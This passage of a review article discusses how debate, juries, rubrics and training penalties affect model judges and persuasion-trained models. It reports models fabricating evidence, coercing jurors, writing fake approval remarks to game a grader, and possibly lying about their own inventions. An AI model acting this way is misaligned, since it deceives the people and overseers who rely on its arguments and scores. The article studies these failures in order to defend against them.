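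### Judges that check and judges that take the critic's word

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) offers a more specific explanation for such mixed results. In its experiments, weaker models judged a stronger model's solutions to programming problems and logic puzzles. The judge could see the whole problem. In debate, a critic read the solution and either agreed or disagreed with it. In consultancy, the model that wrote the solution defended it, and there was no critic.

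Debate raised the judges' F1 scores by 7 to 16 points in three of five pairings of models and made no measurable difference in the other two. In the three pairings that improved, the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge treated the critic's statements as claims to verify. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge at this, and the judge checked much less once the critic had spoken and tended to summarise the critic's opinion as testimony.

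If a critic writes, "The program fails when the list is empty", a judge can check the claim by working through the program with an empty list. If the critic writes, "I have grave concerns about this program", the judge can only decide whether to trust the critic. A judge that accepts the first statement without checking it might well accept the second. An opponent therefore does little to filter out unsupported appeals unless the judge also checks what the opponent says.

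The successful critics mostly helped judges reject wrong solutions. The share of wrong solutions that judges accepted fell by 7 to 10 percentage points, while the share of right solutions that they rejected barely changed. Five pairings is a small sample, and the critic's skill and the judge's checking always occurred together, so the study can't show how much each contributed. Programs and puzzles are also easier to test than most claims about policy.

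A single critique produced nearly all of the gain, and letting both sides reply to each other added no measurable benefit. This result may depend on the judge. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) used debate as a training signal in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* and found that extra rounds helped more when the judge was weaker.

### Scoring evidence first

*AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) found that presentation style alone moved human verdicts by 8.6 percentage points even with an opponent present, though emotion was not among the styles tested. One possible remedy is a rubric, a list of criteria that the judge must apply.

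Prasad and Nguyen (2025), in *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win*, used a rubric of this kind for 60 policy debates between models. Judges assessed

- whether debaters quoted the exact claim they were answering
- how specific and verifiable their evidence was
- whether they explained how it supported the conclusion
- which of the opponent's arguments they had left unanswered
- how well they compared the two sides' effects.

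Debaters also had to say whether each of their opening claims rested on evidence or on a principle, which gives value judgements a legitimate place in the debate.

A rubric that ranks evidence first has different effects from a rule against emotion. The two would probably treat the footbridge passages as follows.

| Passage | Deduct points for emotion | Rank specific, verifiable evidence first |
|---|---|---|
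| The girl's fall | Loses points | Scores well |
| "Picture your own child halfway across" | Loses points | Scores badly |
| The engineer's findings and the county rule | No deduction | Scores well |
| "Sound infrastructure policy balances access against risk" | No deduction | Scores badly |

The rule against emotion penalizes the girl's story despite its evidence and accepts the empty policy language. The evidence-first rubric judges all four correctly, and the judge doesn't have to decide whether the emotion is justified, which human raters often disagree about.

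A serious weakness of the rubric is that it rewards fabrication when the judge can't look up a debater's sources. An invented inspection report, for example, is specific and looks verifiable until someone tries to find it. The rubric could also reward a debater for listing accurate but irrelevant details. It probably works best alongside verified quotations and an opponent who can object to irrelevant points.

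Prasad and Nguyen's results can't show whether the rubric made judges more accurate. They used the same rubric throughout because they were studying how confident the debaters were of winning. Policy debates also have no agreed right answer against which to measure accuracy. To test the rubric, researchers could give two groups of judges the same transcripts of factual debates and give only one group the rubric.

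The confidence results are relevant to the theory that speakers turn to emotion when they know they are losing. On average, debaters put their chance of winning at 73% before seeing the other side's case and at 83% by the end. In 62% of the debates, both sides finished at 75% or higher. A debater that wrongly believes it is winning doesn't have that reason to change tactics, so it might not turn to emotion even when its case is weak.

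### When a few fact checks are worse than none

A judge that can't read the source could still be allowed to ask about it. In a small 2026 experiment, two copies of Llama 3.3 70B debated 106 questions about three fictional worlds. Both had a page of facts about the relevant world. The judge did not, but it could submit claims from the debate to another model that had the page. That model was supposed to answer "yes" if the page supported the claim, "no" if the page contradicted it, and "not addressed" otherwise. The table shows how often the dishonest debater won.

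| Judge | No queries | 1 | 2 | 5 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 1.9% | 8.8% | 9.4% | 5.3% | 0% |
| Llama 3 8B | 18.6% | 21.4% | 26.1% | 23.0% | Not tested |

The larger judge chose the dishonest side in about 30 of 318 debates when it had two queries, compared with six when it had none.

Sometimes the judge checked a true statement by the honest debater and the fact-checking model gave the wrong answer. In one case, the judge asked whether the text said that a group had paid a penalty "without dispute". The page recorded the payment but didn't mention whether there was a dispute, so the answer should have been "not addressed". The model answered "no", which made the honest debater appear to be lying. Errors like this caused about 60% of the larger judge's new mistakes.

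At other times, the judge checked a statement by the dishonest debater that was true but irrelevant. The check correctly returned "yes", and the judge wrongly took this as support for the debater's whole case. This caused about 80% of the smaller judge's new mistakes.

Some invented figures show why both errors are easy to make. Suppose that 95% of an honest debater's claims are true, and 70% of a dishonest debater's. A judge starts with even odds and has one random claim checked. A "yes" should raise the chance that the speaker is honest only to 58%, because dishonest debaters also say many true things. A "no" is much more informative, and should raise the chance that the speaker is dishonest to 86%. But if the fact-checking model also answers "no" to one true claim in ten, that figure falls to 72%. A judge that treats either answer as decisive will make mistakes it might have avoided by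 just reading the debate.

The perfect score with 20 queries came from only 39 debates. At the 1.9% rate seen without queries, we would expect fewer than one dishonest win in 39, so the result doesn't show that 20 queries are better than none, though they do seem better than two. A judge with no knowledge of these worlds was right 98% of the time, which is odd. The question set may have made the truth easy to recognise. In one example, the correct answer cited a year and a 60% loss of toll revenue, while the wrong answer contained no figures. A judge could have done well on such questions by preferring the more specific answer, and a dishonest debater could have exploited that by inventing figures.

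A simple safeguard would be to make the judge state, before each query, how a "yes" or a "no" would change its verdict. If neither would, the claim is irrelevant and checking it would waste a query. The opponent could also suggest which claim to check, because it can identify which of the speaker's claims are false and which ones the case depends on.

### Juries

Debaters that train against one judge may learn that judge's particular weaknesses, a problem researchers call judge hacking. Carro and colleagues tested replacing the judge with a jury, a remedy that Voudouris, Witte and Akata proposed in 2026. If three judges are each right 60% of the time, a majority vote is right 65% of the time when their mistakes are independent, but only 60% when they all make the same mistakes.

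Voting worked fairly well for human judges. Carro and colleagues combined the verdicts of three people who had read the same debate separately. The majority's accuracy rose by 19 percentage points, from 43.1% before the debate to 62.5% after it, while the members' individual accuracy rose by about 13 points. Giving more weight to confident members raised the group's accuracy after the debate to 65.3%. Discussing the debate with each other barely changed people's accuracy, which was 63.0% before and 62.2% after.

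Juries of models did worse. Most panels were made up of copies of Claude Sonnet 4, some instructed to hold a true belief about the topic and others a false one. Voting produced no significant gain. Requiring the panel to agree lowered its accuracy from 49.0% after the debate to 44.0%, mostly because panels with a correct majority abandoned the right answer during discussion. Even without that requirement, a lone judge with the right answer gave it up 26% of the time, while a lone judge with the wrong answer corrected it 18% of the time. Seven judges were not significantly better than three.

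Discussion did help seven-judge panels that mixed several models, raising their accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3%. The judges were also told to play people of different backgrounds, so either kind of diversity could explain the gain. But mixing models added little in *SLMJury* (2026), a test of small language models as judges. The best of its ten three-model juries was right 89.61% of the time, only 0.06 percentage points more often than the best single judge. The strongest models shared most of their mistakes.

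Repeated votes by a single model can cancel out random errors. When Khan and colleagues had GPT-4 Turbo judge each debate several times and took the majority verdict, accuracy rose by four percentage points, but the same method slightly lowered accuracy in consultancy. If a consultant leaves out the decisive passage, the judge lacks it on every vote.

A moving story could cause the same problem, because it would probably sway most jurors in the same direction. If a story about an injured child left each juror with only a 45% chance of reaching the right verdict, a majority of three would be right 43% of the time and a majority of seven only 39%, even if the jurors voted independently. Adding jurors would help only if something else, such as a verified line from the repair record, first raised each juror's chance above 50%.

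## Training experiments: rewarding persuasion and penalising bad appeals

Researchers have begun to test what models learn when training rewards them for persuading a judge, and whether the models argue more honestly when certain appeals reduce the reward.

In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026), Wei, Desai and colleagues trained small language models to act as prosecutors and rewarded them for changing a juror's belief. *Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion* (2026) describes a similar method that rewards a model after every turn for shifting the listener's beliefs.

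### A prosecutor with a fixed list of evidence

The cases come from the Old Bailey, London's central criminal court, and date from 1674 to 1913. Each has a description of the charge and a fixed list of evidence, which the prosecutor can see but the juror cannot. The prosecutor makes three arguments for conviction. After each, the juror, a larger model, replies and gives the probability that the defendant is guilty. A neutral juror starts at 0.5 and a stubborn juror at 0.1.

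The reward was the juror's final belief minus the initial belief, plus a small bonus for using the right format. Wei and colleagues trained two Qwen3 models, with about 4 billion and 8 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), on 1,121 cases and tested them on another 100. An auditing model then checked the prosecutor's claims against the list for fabrications.

Parts of the set-up encouraged fabrication. The prosecutor earned as much for raising belief in a weak case as in a strong one. The juror's instructions also stated that all evidence the prosecutor revealed was true. Grossman's apple sellers could guarantee what they said, but nothing enforced the guarantee given to this juror. The prosecutor's instructions included a request to be honest, but ignoring it did not reduce the reward.

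### What the models learned

After 100 training steps, the average belief shift against a stubborn juror rose from 0.49 to 0.86 for the smaller model and from 0.37 to 0.86 for the larger one, out of a possible 0.9. Fabrications rose from about one per game to more than six. The smaller model fabricated something in nearly every game after training against a stubborn juror, compared with 73% of games after training against a neutral one.

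The models also put more pressure on the juror, writing lines such as "I urge you to update your belief" or stating that the probability of guilt was now over 90%. Wei and colleagues call this belief coercion because it dictates a conclusion instead of supporting it.

In one case, George Ackerman and David Gutteridge stood trial for stealing a sailor's bag of clothes. The smaller model, acting as prosecutor, relied mostly on real evidence in its first argument and moved a stubborn juror from 0.1 to 0.45. The juror complained that there was no confession. In its next argument, the model invented a handwritten note from Gutteridge that read, "I took the clothes. Put them under the bed. Don't tell." It also invented surveillance video from a public house, although the collection's trials end in 1913, before such video existed.

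This prosecutor ran short of evidence and made up two claims. Both are specific, checkable and worded fairly neutrally, so an overseer looking for emotional appeals would have found little to object to.

The models also fabricated more when persuading a buyer to view a house or advising a patient on nutrition, tasks they had not been trained on.

### Which techniques went with larger belief shifts

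The auditor checked for a list of 42 strategies based on Zeng's. Wei and colleagues class 31 as aligned, meaning acceptable, and 11 as misaligned because they distort the evidence or coerce the juror. Storytelling, appeals to positive emotion, and appeals to negative emotions such as fear and guilt all count as aligned, whatever the evidence in the case.

The researchers analysed 8,800 games against a stubborn juror to see which strategies were associated with larger belief shifts. A simple correlation would be misleading because some cases have better evidence and some instructions produce better arguments. They therefore estimated the effects of each case and of each combination of model and instructions, and subtracted them from both the final belief and the record of which strategies appeared. For example, suppose a case usually ends at 0.70 and a particular combination of model and instructions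 usually adds 0.05. The expected final belief is 0.75, so a game that ends at 0.80 is 0.05 above it. The adjusted correlation shows whether games with a given strategy tend to end with a higher belief than expected.

Misrepresentation, belief coercion and false information were among the strategies most strongly associated with larger shifts, and training increased these three most. Logical appeals and anchoring (setting an early reference point for later judgements) were also associated with larger shifts. Several misaligned strategies had the largest associations, ahead of emotional appeals and storytelling, which Wei and colleagues do not single out when they discuss the results.

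These associations don't prove that a strategy caused the shift. Wei and colleagues varied the instructions, and some allowed only one strategy, but the adjustment removes the average effect of each set of instructions. The remaining associations come from differences in what the model happened to write under the same instructions.

The adjustment also removes differences in the strength of the cases, so the analysis can't show whether models made more emotional appeals when the evidence was weak. Researchers could probably find out from the same games by having people rate the strength of each evidence list without seeing any arguments, then comparing the rates of emotional appeals in weak and strong cases.

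### Deception or failure to recognise a fabrication

A model that invents a note may be able to recognise that the note is not on the list, or may have lost track of what is. Wei and colleagues tried to distinguish these possibilities by asking the models about their own inventions. They collected 100 fabricated claims from each of three versions of each model: before training, halfway through, and after 100 steps. Each version then judged whether the claims were facts about the case.

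The researchers asked the model whether the fabricated claim was true, both directly, with only the case and the evidence, and in its role as prosecutor. They asked the in-role question in the middle of the trial, just before the point where the fabrication had appeared, and stated that the prosecutor had to answer truthfully for the court record. A model that used the claim in court but rejects it when asked looks deceptive, while one that accepts it as true may have failed to recognise the fabrication.

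The results suggest that, as training went on, the models both fabricated more blatantly and became worse at recognising fabrications. Any given version found fabrications from later in training easier to recognise, but later versions were worse than earlier ones at recognising the same fabrications. All versions made more mistakes in role than when asked directly.

The in-role answers are hard to interpret because a model keeping up a lie would also answer "true". Wei and colleagues attribute the extra mistakes to failures of recognition under pressure, but some may be deception.

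### The remedies and what they cost

Wei and colleagues' simplest remedy was to give the prosecutor definitions of all 42 strategies and forbid the 11 misaligned ones. Before any training, this guidance lowered the number of misaligned strategies per game by 6.2% for the smaller model and 13.8% for the larger one.

Fine-tuning each model on 614 games in which the auditor had found nothing misaligned helped more. Misaligned strategies fell by 19.2% and 27.2% when the games came from the model itself, and by 45.1% and 16.4% when they came from GPT-5.4-mini, a stronger model.

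These gains shrank quickly once training rewarded belief shift alone, although models that had learned from GPT-5.4-mini stayed somewhat better behaved. In one game, the prosecutor wrote in its private reasoning that it would avoid every forbidden strategy, including false claims. It then planned to present a threatening letter that was not on the list, and called this "evidence-based persuasion".

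The researchers subtracted 0.3 from the prosecutor's reward for each misaligned strategy that the auditor found. This penalty equals what the prosecutor would gain by raising the juror's belief by 30 percentage points.

| Training | Misaligned strategies per game (4B, 8B) | Belief shift (4B, 8B) |
|---|---|---|
| Belief reward alone, 100 steps | Up by more than 25% for both | Up by about 76% and 132% |
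| With penalties, 200 steps | Down by 56.7% and 55.3% | Up by 27.3% and 26.0% |
| With penalties, after GPT-5.4-mini's demonstrations, 200 steps | Down by 72.1% and 60.5% | Up by 31.0% and 48.5% |

The comparison is approximate because the penalised models had guidance and the models in the top row did not. Still, penalties clearly removed much of the gain in persuasion. Combining guidance, GPT-5.4-mini's demonstrations and penalties worked best overall, with a trade-off similar to those of GPT-5.4-mini and GPT-5.5.

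Some of the lost persuasion was not worth having. With belief reward alone, a stubborn juror ended up about 96% sure of guilt on average, across cases with good and bad evidence. A juror who stays doubtful when the evidence is thin has judged better, even though the prosecutor receives less reward.

A penalised model could still win. In the case of the sailor's bag, it produced no note or video and relied on the constable's discovery of the clothes, the locked room and the defendants' false denials. The juror's belief reached 0.82 after two arguments. Neither argument mentioned the testimony of Ackerman's wife that she had carried the bag into the front room herself, which an opponent could have read aloud. The model was not penalised for this omission because leaving out unhelpful evidence is not one of the 11 misaligned strategies.

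Penalties reduced coercion more than distortion, perhaps because a model can stop coercing by changing its wording but may not detect its own fabrications. The design of the penalty may also have contributed, since the penalty for false information was the same whether a game contained one fabrication or seven.

The remaining remedy added a task to the persuasion training. Wei and colleagues had the models practise telling real evidence from fabricated evidence. Some of the false examples were real items with one detail changed, so that length and style would not give them away. Accuracy on this task became almost perfect, but the number of misaligned strategies barely changed. The models had learned to recognise fabrications, but the training still rewarded using them and did not penalise it.

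### Training against a critic

Overseers can also reward a second model for exposing bad arguments, without having to list forbidden strategies. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* tests this on competition-style mathematics problems. The researchers had the right answers but used them only to measure results. A solver wrote a solution, and a fixed, weaker model judged it eight times. The solver's reward was the share of votes that accepted the answer. In the debate version, a critic attacked the solution before the vote, and the critic's reward was the share of votes that rejected the answer.

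Without a critic, the solver's reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. This is reward hacking, in which a model raises its score by exploiting errors in the scoring. The solver learned to write comments as if the judge or a critic had already approved its work. About 30% of the way through training, roughly 90% of its solutions contained such comments.

One problem was about a secretary who types letters from the top of a pile while the boss adds nine letters, in order, during the day. By lunch the secretary has typed letter 8, and the question is how many typing orders are possible in the afternoon. The solver assumed that letter 9 would always come first after lunch, and answered 128. The correct answer is 704, because the secretary may already have typed letter 9, or it may arrive after some of the remaining letters have been typed. The solution included the remarks "Bob can't find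 flaws" (Bob is the critic) and "Easy win", and the judge accepted it. These remarks give the judge no reason to believe the answer, though they don't appeal to fear or pity.

The judge stayed better at telling right answers from wrong ones with a critic than without one. The solver's accuracy peaked at 74.7% with a critic and 72.6% without one, compared with 77.3% for a model trained directly on the right answers. The difference between the two peaks is small, but accuracy stayed near its peak with a critic and declined without one. That probably matters more, because overseers who lack the right answers can't tell when to stop training.

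The critic also learned bad tactics. In early runs without a word limit, it won almost every time by writing at length. With a limit of 150 words, it used bold text and emphatic language. Against a deliberately weakened judge, it made up quotations from the solution and falsely claimed that the solver had misread the question.

Rewards overrode instructions here as well. Some critics were told to act as an "Honest Broker" and confirm correct solutions, while others were told to present the strongest case against the solution, but both learned the same adversarial, nitpicking style. The effect could also be benign, as when solvers told to deceive the judge with wrong answers went back to solving the problems because that earned more reward.

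Every judge in the study was told to "Ignore persuasive language", but the solver without a critic still fooled its judge, so the instruction was not enough on its own. The study can't show whether it helped, because every judge received it. Repeating the training without it would measure its effect. *Can You Trick the Grader?* (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) found that such warnings only partly protected older models from persuasive wording when they graded incorrect mathematics answers.

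Such an instruction could also encourage fabrication. Wei and colleagues told their stubborn juror to discount "merely rhetorical arguments" and hold out for specific, well-supported proof. Prosecutors fabricated more when arguing to this juror than to the neutral one. The instruction may not be the cause, because the two jurors also started from different beliefs. But inventing specifics is an obvious way to win over a judge who demands them and can't check them.

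### An illustrative penalty

Wei and colleagues penalised fabrication and coercion but never emotion, since their list treats every emotional appeal as acceptable. A penalty could also cover emotion that the evidence does not warrant. The following formula and all its figures are invented for illustration:

score = belief shift − a × unsupported claims − b × disproportionate emotion

Unsupported claims are fabrications. Disproportionate emotion is the strength of the appeal, on a scale from 0 to 4, minus the strength that the evidence warrants, or zero if the appeal is no stronger than the evidence warrants. The values of a and b are 0.10 and 0.05.

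Two debaters compete to represent the side that wants to close the footbridge. Debater A describes the girl's fall and cites the engineer's report. Debater B tells the audience to picture their own children in the river and invents a second inspection with two alarming findings.

| | Debater A | Debater B |
|---|---|---|
| Belief shift | 0.30 | 0.45 |
| Unsupported claims | 0 | 2 |
| Strength of emotion | 3 | 4 |
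| Strength that the evidence warrants | 3 | 1 |
| Disproportionate emotion | 0 | 3 |
| **Score with the formula** | **0.30** | 0.45 − 0.20 − 0.15 = **0.10** |
| **Score if all emotion costs 0.05 per point** | 0.30 − 0.15 = **0.15** | 0.45 − 0.20 − 0.20 = **0.05** |

Belief shift alone would rank B first, while the formula ranks A first. A flat penalty on all emotion also ranks A first, but it can discourage relevant appeals. Suppose a neutral version of A's argument, without the girl, shifts belief by 0.25. Under the flat penalty, it would score 0.25 and the original 0.15, so training would discourage mentioning a true and relevant accident. Under the formula, the original still scores higher, at 0.30 to 0.25.

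The penalty a must be larger when the auditor misses more fabrications. Suppose each fabrication raises belief by 0.12 and the auditor catches 80% of them. If a is 0.10, the average penalty per fabrication is 0.08, so inventing evidence still increases the total reward. To remove that incentive, a must be above 0.12 / 0.8, or 0.15.

A very large penalty a can also discourage honest claims. If the auditor wrongly flags 5% of supported claims and a is 0.5, the average penalty for each honest claim is 0.025. A model whose honest claims each add only 0.02 to belief would earn a higher reward by leaving them out.

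### Objections to penalties

A model penalised for fabrication and excessive emotion may turn to jargon. The footbridge passage about "sound infrastructure policy" contains no unsupported facts and no emotion, so if it shifts belief by 0.20, it receives the full 0.20 as reward. Under a flat penalty on emotion, it would even score higher than the girl's story. Penalties therefore need to be combined with some reward for evidence, such as the evidence-first rubric that judges used in policy debates.

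Rewarding evidence may lead a model to give too many facts. An overseer could limit the length of arguments, or credit only the three most relevant claims and let the opponent dispute their relevance. The word limits in the mathematics experiments kept the critic from dominating, but they also left it less room to explain subtle errors. The penalty should depend on the number of unsupported claims, not their share of the total, because a model with five fabrications and five true claims could cut its share of fabrications from 50% to 9% by adding 45 true claims. The number matters because, in the experiments with people, models that supplied more facts also supplied more false ones.

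Unreliable labels are a more serious problem, but labels for fabrication seem more reliable than labels for emotion. Human reviewers agreed with Wei and colleagues' auditor on 95% of its verdicts about misaligned strategies in 30 games, with a kappa of 0.81. They were reviewing verdicts the auditor had already given, which may have raised agreement.

Even with a fixed list, some cases are borderline. Wei and colleagues illustrate their test of deception with an example from an 1804 murder trial, the claim that nobody reported seeing a phantom on the night of the killing. Under the auditor's instructions, statements about what is absent do not count as fabrications. People agree much less about whether an emotional appeal is justified, so b should probably stay small and apply only where several raters independently find a clear excess.

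A model can learn to exploit an auditor's consistent errors, so it may learn to please the classifier instead of arguing honestly. The mathematics experiments give some support to this worry. In those experiments, learning to fool the judge carried over to new problems more easily than learning to solve problems did, perhaps because a model can exploit the same weakness in a judge on many questions.

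The experiments with prosecutors don't fully answer this worry. One model, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, served as the juror, assigned the penalties and measured the results, so some of the reported fall in misaligned strategies could reflect distortions that it failed to detect. About half of the checkpoints in the human review were penalised models, which is reassuring, but 30 games is a small sample. Wei and colleagues found similar trade-offs with a juror from a different family of models, but they didn't vary the auditor in that test.

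An overseer could keep a second auditor out of training. If the training auditor's count of fabrications fell from six per game to one while the second auditor's fell only from six to four, the model would have learned mostly to avoid detection by the training auditor.

### Rewriting arguments before judging

An overseer can also remove stylistic features, such as formatting, before the judge reads the argument, instead of penalising the speaker. In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) gave five model judges pairs of answers with the same content, one in plain prose and one with markdown, which adds headings, bold text and lists. Four of the judges strongly preferred markdown. On a sample of 30 pairs, those four chose it 73% to 97% of the time, compared with 57% for human annotators. Stripping out the formatting would be easy and need not change any facts.

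Rewriting the words is riskier. Priest (2026) tested it in *Same Facts, Different Remedy*, using consumer complaints about financial companies. Language models rewrote each complaint in 36 styles that suggested writers of different ages, places, education and social status. GPT-4o-mini then chose a remedy for each version, and was slightly more generous when the style suggested a college education or higher status. When it rewrote every complaint in one plain, polite style before deciding, the education gap fell by 94% and the status gap by 87%, and its decisions remained about as sensitive to changes in the facts.

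The same rewriting worked less well for Jev, a model that gives a probability for each remedy. It reversed the direction of Jev's age and education gaps. It also did not clearly make individual decisions more stable for either system, perhaps because decisions can also respond to the new wording of each rewrite. Two other models audited the standardised complaints. At least one found a material change of fact in 6.5% of them, but both did in only 0.2%.

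Priest compared kinds of writer rather than emotional and neutral complaints, so the study is only indirect evidence about emotional appeals. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) suggests that a shared style can reduce bias even if it isn't neutral. Model judges tend to favour their own answers, and rewriting both of the answers being compared in an "attractive" style cut one measure of this bias from 18.7% to 7.2% for a small Llama model. Some of the bias remained, perhaps because the judges also preferred the content of their own answers.

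Neutral rewriting would affect each footbridge passage differently. "Picture your own child halfway across" would shrink to little more than a recommendation to close the bridge, which would make the lack of evidence obvious. The account of the girl's fall would keep its facts but sound less alarming, and a flat description can understate a real danger, as Deigh argued. The policy jargon might stay unchanged. An invented inspection report would also remain, and a calm official tone might make it more believable. Rewriting therefore can't replace checking the claims. A cautious overseer could show the judge both versions and investigate cases where the verdict changes.

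Another option is to train the judge. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) reports that training judges on examples of known biases reduced several of those biases, but concludes that the problem is "far from solved".

### Adjusting ratings for tone

Researchers can also correct ratings after people have voted. On Chatbot Arena, a public website, users compare two models' answers to the same request and vote for the better one, and the site ranks the models by these votes. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) adjusted the rankings for length and markdown, which changed the order of the models. *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* (Chen, Chiang and Li, 2025) also adjusted for emojis and emotional tone.

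The adjustment uses logistic regression, which in simplified form looks like this:

log-odds that A beats B = quality of A − quality of B + c × (style of A − style of B)

The votes determine both the quality scores and c, which measures how much a difference in style helps. Suppose A beats B 60% of the time, a log-odds of about 0.41, and A's warmer tone accounts for 0.30 of that. The remaining 0.11 means A would win about 53% of the time if the two had the same tone.

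In the actual data, "very positive" answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time. After the adjustment, expressive models such as Grok-3 dropped in the rankings and more subdued ones such as Claude 3.7 rose. Arena describes the analysis as observational, because warmer answers may also be better in ways the regression doesn't measure. If so, the adjustment would remove credit those answers deserved.

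The tone labels also limit this method's use as a training reward. The labelling model was told to ignore the user's messages and the emotional character of the subject, so its labels don't show whether a tone suited the situation. An adjustment based on them would discount a fitting expression of alarm as heavily as a manipulative one. Researchers could avoid this by replacing overall tone with the disproportionate emotion in the formula above, but they would then need to judge whether the emotion was justified, which people often disagree about.
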